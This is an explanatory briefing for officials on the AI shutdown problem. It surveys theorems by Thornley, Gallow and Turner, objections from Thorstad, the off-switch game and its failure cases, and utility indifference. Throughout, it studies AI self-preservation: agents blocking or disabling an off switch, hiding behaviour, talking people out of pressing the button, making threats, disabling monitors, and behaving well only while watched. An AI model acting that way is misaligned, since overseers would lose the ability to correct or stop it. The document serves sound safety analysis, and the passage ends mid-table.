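Thornley, a philosopher, proves a more general version of the argument, which does not require the agent to have a numerical score. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the outcome in which someone presses it will reliably try to cause one. This is because interfering shifts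 probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more, and in this set-up interfering has no downside for the agent.

Five of the conditions describe an agent that chooses consistently and thinks at least one step ahead. For example, if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. It also prefers a better chance of a better outcome. The remaining condition is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button if everything else turns out the same. This condition serves the same purpose as the compliance premise, and in the records example it means a weight of zero.

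An agent with no preference about the button might avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Thornley's second theorem shows that it is hard for a useful agent to have no such preference. Suppose an agent looks for facts and prefers finding more of them. It might have a short run or a long one, and find between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always either prefers one run in a pair or counts the two as exactly equal, and its preferences are consistent, at most six pairs can be ties. In each of the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the runs, and so has a reason to cause or prevent the pressing of the button.

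A third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. Thornley shows that it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Patience helps make an agent useful on long projects, so a developer who makes an agent better at such projects may also make it willing to give up more to stay on.

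*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law and governance of interrupting AI agents, summarizes the theorems as showing that agents meeting "seemingly modest" conditions often try to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed. Most of the conditions are modest, but one is indifference to tampering. An official who hears only the summary could miss this and mistake the theorems for a forecast. Thornley uses the theorems as a guide for designers, who must make an agent break at least one of the conditions to be sure that it will leave the button alone. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to break while keeping it safe to shut down.

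### Systems with more than one goal

Thorstad, also a philosopher, examines whether these arguments show that it is hard to build capable agents that shut down when about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. One of Thorstad's objections is that a system can have many goals, and some may favour compliance. Staying on may help the agent finish the transfer but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing its goals and how much weight each one has.

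This is logically right, and Omohundro partly anticipated it. His abstract for *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the chess robot would even kill to stay on because nothing in its simple scoring of chess games counts against murder. Today's developers also train their agents to follow instructions and avoid harm, which probably gives compliance some weight.

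The best reply comes from Thornley, who doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an agent to be averse to preventing shutdown. Suppose they reward an agent for letting a person reach the off button and penalise it for getting in the way. After enough training, it reliably lets the person through. It may have learned to leave shutdown to people, or only to avoid physically blocking the button. In the second case, it could still prevent shutdown by hiding behaviour that people would dislike, talking them out of pressing the button, making threats, getting another agent to block them, or building a decoy button. Developers can train against each method they think of, but a capable agent might find another.

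The aversion could also be too weak. It might be strong enough in every training exercise but not when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal, as in a higher-stakes version of the records example. Thornley notes that nobody can yet tell from a trained model how strong its aversion is.

Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this aversion into an agent only if it were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An agent can be less than perfectly obedient without having those inclinations, just as Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys but will not eat its owner.

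Thornley shows that no one can currently be sure a trained aversion will hold, not that it will fail. This is enough to cast doubt on an assurance that a system can be switched off, because that assurance requires the aversion to hold in every situation that matters. To say that a system will resist, a briefer needs evidence that it gives compliance too little weight, which the argument itself does not supply.

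### A stop request as a warning

In Thornley's theorem, the agent knows that someone may press the button, but nobody asks it to stop. Thorstad thinks this leaves out something important and uses the dog again to illustrate it. Left alone, the dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather do so. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to.

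A request to stop can change the agent's choice in two ways. If the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, it will value continuing less once someone has asked it to stop. The request is also evidence, since people who urgently ask a system to stop may have seen a danger that it has missed. Suppose an urgent request leads the records agent to estimate a 20% chance that continuing will do serious harm, which it counts as −5. The expected score for continuing falls from 0.90 to 0.90 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.10. Stopping scores 0, so the agent stops, even if it gives no separate weight to compliance. Some researchers have built on this idea by designing systems that are uncertain about what people want.

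The reply is that the warning gives the agent a reason to stop only if the agent gives weight to the harm. If its score depends on the transfer alone, the −5 becomes 0, and continuing is better again. Thorstad accepts that the argument could be rescued if we assume agents will be badly confused about people's preferences or care little about them, but says this assumption needs a defense. A shutdown request can also be poor evidence of danger, because people also shut systems down to save money or install updates. An agent that has seen many routine shutdowns may treat an urgent one as routine too.

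Another weakness is that a shutdown request can affect only what the agent does after receiving it. If the agent has already hidden the behaviour that would have worried people, they may never make the request.

The objection still has a practical use. If requests work partly by conveying information, operators should give reasons when they tell an agent to stop. Thorstad recommends something similar after reviewing tests of language models.

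### Ordinary shutdowns and catastrophes

Thorstad also argues that even if an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown in many everyday situations, it would not necessarily resist when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals. An agent tasked with keeping a ministry's records in order, for example, would fail if the catastrophe destroyed the ministry. A briefer who claims that an agent would resist in catastrophic cases would need to show that it gives human welfare no weight, or that its other goals often outweigh even a catastrophe.

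An agent may do the important tampering long before a catastrophe, without foreseeing the consequences or having to choose catastrophe over compliance. For example, it might disable a monitoring program because the program keeps interrupting its work. If something goes badly wrong months later, the program will not be running to alert people.

Officials also have to deal with disasters much smaller than extinction. An agent that would reliably shut down before an existential catastrophe could still resist shutdown in an emergency of the size the AI Kill Switch Act covers. Thorstad's objection does little to weaken claims about such emergencies. It is a strong objection to moving from an agent protecting its task to human extinction without further argument.

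### How many goals favour staying on?

Briefers sometimes say that a system would avoid shutdown whatever its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), Gallow tests this kind of claim with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would favour.

Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes too much time and will probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to collect extra resources, since doing so would delay the milk. Gallow proves that, in a one-off decision, an agent with random desires is equally likely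 to prefer either of any two options, so there is no general tendency to favour survival.

Agents with random desires do have three narrower tendencies: they favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep their desires unchanged, and choices that leave more options later. A game that offers a different prize each day illustrates the third. The agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it takes the first only one time in five. Shutdown is a bit like taking the first prize, because it rules out all the later options.

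But keeping options open can mean taking risks with survival. Gallow describes an agent that can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are chosen at random, the agent will probably play, because playing could lead to many more choices.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that an argument about human override needs only two of the tendencies Gallow confirms, the tendency to keep one's desires and the tendency to keep one's options open. People who can switch a system off can threaten both. Gallow agrees in part, noting that an agent inclined to keep its desires may be unlikely to allow a shutdown meant to change them. A system would then be more likely to resist being shut down for retraining than being paused overnight. *The Veto Variable* concedes that the strength of these tendencies is an open question.

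A simpler reply is that real systems do not get their goals at random. Gallow acknowledges that training a system for a task may make it more likely to have the goal of doing that task, but sets the point aside. The operators of the records agent know what goal they gave it, and they can see that this goal gives it a reason to stay on without a theorem about all possible goals. But training can also give the agent goals that favour compliance, so the fact that its goals aren't random does not settle whether it would resist shutdown.

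*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three strengths of such claims. A goal is weakly convergent if a randomly generated agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. "Any AI would resist being switched off" is a claim of absolute convergence. Gallow's results support only the weaker claim of "more likely", and only for certain choices.

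*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns agents that find the best possible plan for a given reward function, a rule that scores each situation. In a range of settings, the best plan for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. To see why, suppose an agent can end up switched off, in state A or in state B, and its goal determines how these three outcomes rank from best to worst. "Off" comes first in only two of the six possible rankings. With ten possible end states, it would come first in only a tenth of the rankings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result beyond agents that plan perfectly.

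"Most" here refers to possible goals, and developers do not choose among these at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but knowing this is little help in predicting what a novelist will write next. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection in more technical terms, arguing that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has. The counting argument is still a useful answer to anyone who thinks that resistance would require a strange or malicious goal, but it would have to account for training to show how likely a trained system is to resist.

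### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for the effect of training. Training rewards an agent for what it does in the situations it meets, and many goals would have earned the same rewards. The researchers assume that the agent has learned one of these goals. They then consider a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown. The proof again works by swapping goals. For any goal that fits the training and favours shutdown, there is another that fits equally well and favours carrying on, and the more ways there are to carry on, the more such goals there are.

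Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before and no one has taught them about albino snakes. If every goal that fitted their past experience were equally likely, the chance of their leaving the snake alone would be no better than a half, and it would fall with each new thing they could do with the snake. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably. A system that has learned to honour stop requests might therefore honour them in new situations too.

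This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a prediction. Thorstad accepts that systems sometimes fail in unfamiliar situations. He also accepts that a lack of practice with stop requests in training would be a reasonable worry, though the theorem does not establish it.

A system can generalise well from the wrong lesson. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system with harmful goals that behaves as people prefer only while it predicts that supervisors would penalise it for doing otherwise. During training, this earns the same rewards as real compliance, just as a person who has learned "don't steal while the owner is watching" behaves the same in front of the owner as one who has learned "don't steal". The difference appears when the system detects that training has ended. The paper also speculates that such systems could gain enough power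 to threaten humanity.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the more hopeful possibility that training systems not to seek power may not be very hard if developers actively try. Evolution produced ambitious humans, but without any attempt to prevent ambition. The paper still predicts that, by default, systems which plan strategically towards problematic objectives will show some incentive to seek power. Developers may be able to prevent this, but how often they succeed would have to be tested.

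### The premises an official needs

An official needs all five premises to follow the argument, but they fit into one sentence. If an AI system chooses its actions to achieve a goal, can tell that a shutdown would interfere with that goal, and can prevent the shutdown, it has a reason to do so, and it will act on that reason unless something it weighs more heavily favours complying. The official needs to know about that exception, but not about Thornley's six conditions or the counting of reward functions.

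Short versions of the argument tend to leave out its last steps. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives roughly this version: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when you are off, you should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. It states the goal and the effect of a shutdown, but not whether the machine can foresee the shutdown, whether it can do anything about it, or whether anything else matters to it more. Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead leaves out the same things.

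Foresight is the least serious omission in these versions, because most listeners will assume that a capable system can predict the consequences of a shutdown. Leaving out the system's ability to affect the shutdown is more serious because it makes a chatbot in a browser window sound as worrying as an agent that can change the settings on its own servers.

Compliance with shutdown is the most damaging thing to leave out of the explanation, because without it a conditional argument becomes a prediction, and officials don't learn about the factor that developers can most directly change. An official who knows about this factor can ask a developer for evidence that the system still complies when a shutdown is certain and its task is nearly finished.

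## The off-switch game and when a machine gains by deferring to people

The records agent in the earlier examples is certain of its task, so a shutdown can only get in its way. Suppose instead that the agent is trying to do what the ministry wants but is unsure what that is. If someone reaches for the off switch, the agent learns something about what the ministry wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea.

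The game has two players, a machine and a person. The machine is considering an action that may be good or bad for the person. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once and leave the person no chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means telling the person what it proposes to do and waiting for the person to allow the action or switch the machine off. Because the machine can disable the switch, pressing it is a request to stop rather than a cut-off outside the machine's control.

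Let U be the value of the action to the person, which is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm. Switching the machine off has a value of 0. The machine's objective is the best result for the person, but it has only a list of possible values for U and a probability for each. E[U] is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities.

Acting at once is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so without the person's help the machine can expect max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two. Now suppose it defers to a rational person, meaning in this game someone who allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The result is U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). The difference is what the machine gains by deferring:

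gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain is positive if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and zero if it is certain which.

The machine does not need to value obedience for this to work, just as the records agent did not need to when it learned of serious harm from an urgent request. Thorstad calls this approach a standard solution to the shutdown problem.

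### Deleting the old records

Suppose the agent has copied the ministry's records to the new system and is considering deleting the originals. It estimates a 70% chance that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them saves money and U is +10. It estimates a 30% chance that some department still uses them, in which case U is −20.

Deleting at once is worth (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −20) = 1. Deferring to a records manager who always knows the right answer is worth (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7. The gain of 6 is the expected damage the manager prevents.

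Real managers make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the right answer is yes or no. Deferring is then worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e, which is more than 1 when e is below about 0.46. Asking is still worthwhile if the manager is wrong four times in ten, but not if the manager decides by tossing a coin, because deferring is then worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that goes off at random to a lightning strike, which gives the machine no information about whether its plan was good.

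The agent's confidence matters as much as the manager's skill:

| What the agent believes about U | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −200 | 7.9 | 9.9 − 11.9e | 0.17 |
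| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never better |

An agent that is 99% sure it should delete the files will ask first only if it expects the manager to be wrong less than about one time in fifty. Few people are that reliable when they're busy. But if the agent recognises a 1% chance of a much bigger loss, such as destroying the only copy of something, it has good reason to ask even a fairly careless manager. So a confident agent can still defer, provided it hasn't underestimated how bad a mistake would be.

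Sometimes a machine should not defer to the person nearest it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has better information than the toddler about what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The paper also models people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β at 5, the records manager would wrongly refuse a +10 deletion about 12% of the time but wrongly allow a −20 deletion only about 2% of the time. Deferring would be worth about 6.1, compared with 5.4 if the manager made both mistakes 12% of the time. This assumption favours deferring, and it may be wrong for the cases that worry people most, because a plan with very large consequences may also be harder to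 understand than a routine one.

If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain has a simple form:

gain = σ² × (how sharply the person responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The response term is the average increase in the chance of approval when the action gets slightly better. The machine therefore gains more by deferring when it is less certain how good the action is and when the person is better at telling good actions from bad ones. It gains less when it strongly expects the action to be good or strongly expects it to be bad.

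Designers can't make a machine as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what the ministry wants would not know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches what it actually doesn't know, and that extra uncertainty does more harm when the machine has more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a machine too certain to accept correction and one too inefficient to be worth using. A company selling agents will probably feel more pressure from customers who are asked for permission too often than from those who are asked too seldom.

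### What the result assumes

The argument for deferring holds only if the agent cares about what the person wants, is uncertain about it, and treats the person's choice as informative. An agent that cares only about finishing the transfer still has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to the manager and loses whenever the manager is wrong. An agent that regards the manager's choice as random has no reason to wait for it.

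The game is also simpler than most real decisions. For example, it assumes the agent loses nothing by asking. In the 70% case the agent would give up as much as 6 to consult a manager who is always right, but in the 99% case it would give up at most 0.2. An agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour could easily lose more than that by waiting for someone to read a message. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for asking to the model, which reduces the value of deferring by the same amount.

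The game also simplifies by assuming that the machine can learn about U only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The records agent could search the ministry's email to find out who still uses the old files. If it expected to learn more from the email than from the manager, it might prevent the manager from shutting it down until it had finished reading. *The Veto Variable* points out that whether such a machine defers depends partly on where it can get its information.

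Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that designs which let people decide on a shutdown work well only if people can judge when one is needed and then carry it out. In the game, the person approves or rejects a single proposed action, but a manager who has to approve two hundred actions in a morning may stop reading them.

Rejecting a proposal also differs from ordering a shutdown, which may interrupt a system in the middle of many tasks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the model by giving the person a separate shutdown command, which it treats as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task the machine is helping with. This is closer to what officials usually mean by an off switch.

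### A mistake in the machine's own model

A machine that is uncertain and treats people's instructions as informative can still ignore them because of an error elsewhere in its design. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory to which the off-switch game belongs. A machine chooses between a modest action that is always worth 1 and an ambitious one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct, and a machine that works properly takes the person's advice.

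Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the machine believes the ambitious action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which, and it can still learn the answer from the person's instruction. But both values are greater than 1, so it takes the ambitious action whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases the real value is −50. This happens 5% of the time overall, for an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the machine can gain in all the other cases combined.

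Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine expects to do well by continuing and so continues. Carey then considers a machine that is hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can recommend the modest action and order a shutdown if the machine does something else. This arrangement is worth 1 in the 90% of cases without the fault and 0 in the other 10%, or 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the faulty machine can find a route to its goal along which the shutdown command never works.

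The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often programmers make such errors. But people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, and the off-switch game guarantees deference only if the machine's model of people's wishes is right in the ways that matter. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The machine would also need to have no reason to remove the module, which is hard to arrange. One attempt is to compensate the machine for being shut down.

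### Information that only the machine has

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. This is often untrue when an agent has read thousands of files that its supervisor has never opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine with information the person lacks may do better by sometimes acting alone, even if the person is perfectly rational and the two want exactly the same thing.

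In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The person doesn't know this. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

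| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The average rises to 7/4 because the assistant now gets the +3 and risks only the −1, while the person still blocks the −5.

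The assistant could solve this case by telling the person which code it has. The person could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, there is at least one best strategy in which it always defers. The same is true if the person already has all the information the machine has. But if the machine has all the information the person has, including what the person wants, it never needs to defer.

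Giving a person somewhat more information can make a machine defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to wait for one type of code and run the other without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers half as often. Letting the machine send a few more messages can also reduce how often it defers. The researchers leave open how common such cases are in practice, and these examples don't show that people are better off knowing less.

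An assistant that acts alone only when that serves the person better can still be a problem. Garber and colleagues argue that the scores in a model may leave out things people care about. Also, from outside, a machine that skips approval because it knows better looks the same as one that skips approval because it is mistaken. A ministry may reasonably accept a somewhat worse average result in return for always being asked before a deletion.

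### Listening to the answer and ignoring it

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines what happens when the machine may misread the person's wishes. In one example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. The assistant estimates that the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. Because asking gains only half a point at most, the assistant does better to book without asking if the risk of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%.

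Answers can mislead for many reasons. The assistant might mishear, or Alice might be lying, joking or unsure. Designers could try to build a machine that ignores these possibilities, but it would understand people poorly and be bad at many useful tasks.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from them. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and the assistant can hear Alice's answer before making its own choice. It loses nothing by listening. But if Alice says no, it still estimates a chance of about 16% that she would like the hotel, with an average benefit of 45 if she would and an average loss of 5 if she wouldn't. The assistant therefore expects a gain of about 2.8 from booking, and it books the hotel despite her answer. To be safe to switch off, a machine has to be bound by the answer, not just willing to ask. An official who watches a demonstration of an agent requesting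 permission should also ask to see what it does when the answer is no.

One could reply that the assistant is behaving sensibly, since Alice probably does want the hotel. Neth agrees, provided the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing partly because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the machine would defer and people could correct it. If answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard for designers to get right.

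Neth gives another reason the machine might not defer, which is that it might not value information. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to pay special attention to the worst case can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead it, and so can a machine that thinks it might mishandle the evidence. This concern seems more remote than misleading answers, which happen every day, but it means that some kinds of caution could make a machine less willing to defer.

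None of this shows that such machines would usually refuse to defer. Neth allows that they might defer most of the time, but argues that one failure could be enough if the action is irreversible, and that there is no good reason to think failures would be extremely rare. The table above suggests a partial answer, since a machine that recognises a small chance of a very large loss will tolerate many more human errors before it stops deferring. That protects people from harms the machine knows are possible, but not from harms it hasn't considered or, as in Carey's example, mistakes for benefits.

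### Whether anyone has built such a machine

Developers do not generally train AI models to play anything like the off-switch game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that the dominant training method for assistants, which rewards responses that human raters like, does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants and can even discourage it from asking clarifying questions. Neth adds that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the theory. A model may still ask for permission or accept a shutdown because its training rewarded doing so, but the theorem does not predict that it will.

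Researchers have made some progress towards building such systems. The off-switch game belongs to a larger family called assistance games, in which a machine helps a person towards a goal that only the person knows. Until recently, researchers had solved only games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where the person's goal could be any of more than 10^400 possible houses. With a simulated person, the assistant did about 27% of the building and cut the person's actions from about 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and a human player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

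This shows that a machine that is uncertain of its goal can still do useful work in a setting much more complex than a hotel booking. But the assistant in the experiment had no off switch to disable, and a misplaced block does little harm. The method also needs an accurate model of how people behave, which is much easier to get for house-building than for running a ministry. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games to train language models, but their experiments do not do this.

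### Two sentences for an official

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told US senators that a more intelligent system pursuing a fixed objective can take steps to pre-empt human interference. He wrote that the situation is worse for language models, because "we don't even know what their objectives are". He worded the claim carefully, saying that such systems "can" do this and tying the danger to objectives that are fixed and wrong. But the statement does not describe the alternative he helped to develop, in which a system is uncertain of its objective and so has a reason to leave the switch alone. A senator who read only the statement could easily conclude that resistance is a property of intelligence and not of particular designs.

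A briefer who has room for only two sentences could put the result like this:

In a simple mathematical model, an AI system has a reason to let people switch it off if it is trying to do what they want, is uncertain what that is, and can rely on their judgement. Developers could aim for such a design, but this result does not show whether any system in use today would accept or resist shutdown.

Here is a version that would mislead:

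"The Off-Switch Game" (2017) analyzes a simplified model in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure whether its action would help the person, and the person would stop it only when the action is harmful, the robot gains by deferring. That gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person makes more mistakes. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring, and it has a reason to disable its off switch if the person might stop it by mistake. The paper shows how an incentive to resist shutdown can arise, but it does not establish that every advanced AI system will resist.

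The misleading version is close enough to the paper to pass a quick check. In the game, a machine that is certain of its goal does have a reason to disable the switch if it expects the person to make mistakes. But the game has no penalty for disabling the switch and gives the machine no other reason to comply, whereas a developer can restrict an agent's permissions or train it to follow stop requests. The second sentence is also wrong because a model that lacks one reason to accept shutdown may still have others.

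Researchers have proved that a helpful machine will always let a person switch it off if the machine has a correct model of what people might want, and the person never makes a mistake and knows everything the machine knows. Officials may also hear the opposite mistake from someone selling an AI system, who could leave out these conditions and say the proof covers every helpful machine.

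## Utility indifference and other designs meant to accept shutdown

The off-switch game works only if the machine aims to do what people want and correctly infers what that is. A developer who can't be sure of either could instead leave the agent's goal as it is, mistakes included, and remove whatever the agent would gain by avoiding shutdown.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with the example of a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. An ordinary goal-directed system would have a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. For an AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only add a step that could go wrong. If such an AI turned against people, it would most likely leave the detonator alone, and they could still use it.

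The designers cannot choose a value for being blown up in advance, because they don't know how much the AI expects to gain by turning against them. Armstrong's solution is a correction calculated from the AI's own estimates.

### Compensating an agent for being switched off

Armstrong is also one of the four authors of the paper that applied this idea to a shutdown button, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. In their model the agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has one scoring rule for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They combine the two like this:

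score = U_N, if nobody presses the button

score = U_S + f, if someone presses it

f = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

E stands for expected value. The correction term f depends on the agent's first action, so the agent recalculates it for each action it considers.

Suppose the agent moving the ministry's records expects 100 points if it keeps running and 5 points for shutting down properly. The correction is 95, so a press is worth 5 + 95 = 100, the same as no press. Now give the button a 30% chance of being pressed, and let blocking it cost the agent 1 point of effort:

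| | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 5) = 71.5 | 99 |
| With the correction | (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 100) = 100 | 99 |

With the correction, blocking the button gains the agent nothing and loses it a point. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will not accept even a tiny loss in its normal work just to make a press more or less likely. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because by then f is fixed and only U_S is left to maximise.

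The correction has to change with the agent's expectations. If the designers fixed it at 95 and the agent came to expect 200 points from staying on, the agent would have a reason to block the button. If it came to expect only 50, shutdown would be worth more and the agent would try to get someone to press the button. Updating the correction avoids both problems. This is an advantage over training an agent to give compliance a fixed weight, which higher stakes or a more certain shutdown can outweigh.

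### What indifference leaves open

An agent that gains nothing by blocking its off switch also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. Suppose the records agent writes a helper program to copy files, and making the helper obey the shutdown button would take time worth 0.1 points. If the agent skips this work and someone presses the button, the helper keeps running, which U_S scores at −1,000 points. The correction then rises to 1,100, so the agent still ends up with 100. If it does the extra work, it gets 99.9, so it leaves the stop function out. A harsher penalty would not change this, because the correction would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and will not make even the slightest effort to ensure that the machines stop on command.

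For the same reason, the agent will not spend effort repairing a broken button or reporting the fault. It also plans exactly as if nobody will press the button. The quickest way to move the records might be to take the old system offline before the new one is ready. That is fine if nothing interrupts the work, but a shutdown halfway through would leave the ministry with neither system.

The correction can also give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. For example, an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails can expect 5 points if it just watches. But suppose it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press would be 10. Because the correction gives the agent that same score after a press, it would get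 10 points either way, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might do damage when things went badly, so that people would press the button for it. Armstrong's original proposal recommended linking the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant, whereas an agent's behaviour can change the probability that people press a button.

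Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They are less hopeful about fixing the problem with the helper program, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it would lose in a shutdown. A version that Armstrong developed separately avoids that failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

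### The conditions for corrigibility

The 2015 paper introduced the term "corrigibility" to the field. Under its definition, a corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them. It also preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

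That is far more than stopping on request. A system could obey every stop request it received and still fail the definition, for example by hiding the behaviour that would have led to a request. For the narrower problem of the shutdown button, Soares and colleagues set five conditions that a scoring rule has to meet, and utility indifference does not meet them all:

| Condition | Does utility indifference meet it? |
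|---|---|
| The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button | Yes |
| It has no reason to prevent a press | Not fully: it may disable anything that would cause a press after good news |
| It has no reason to cause a press | Not fully: it may arrange a press after bad news |
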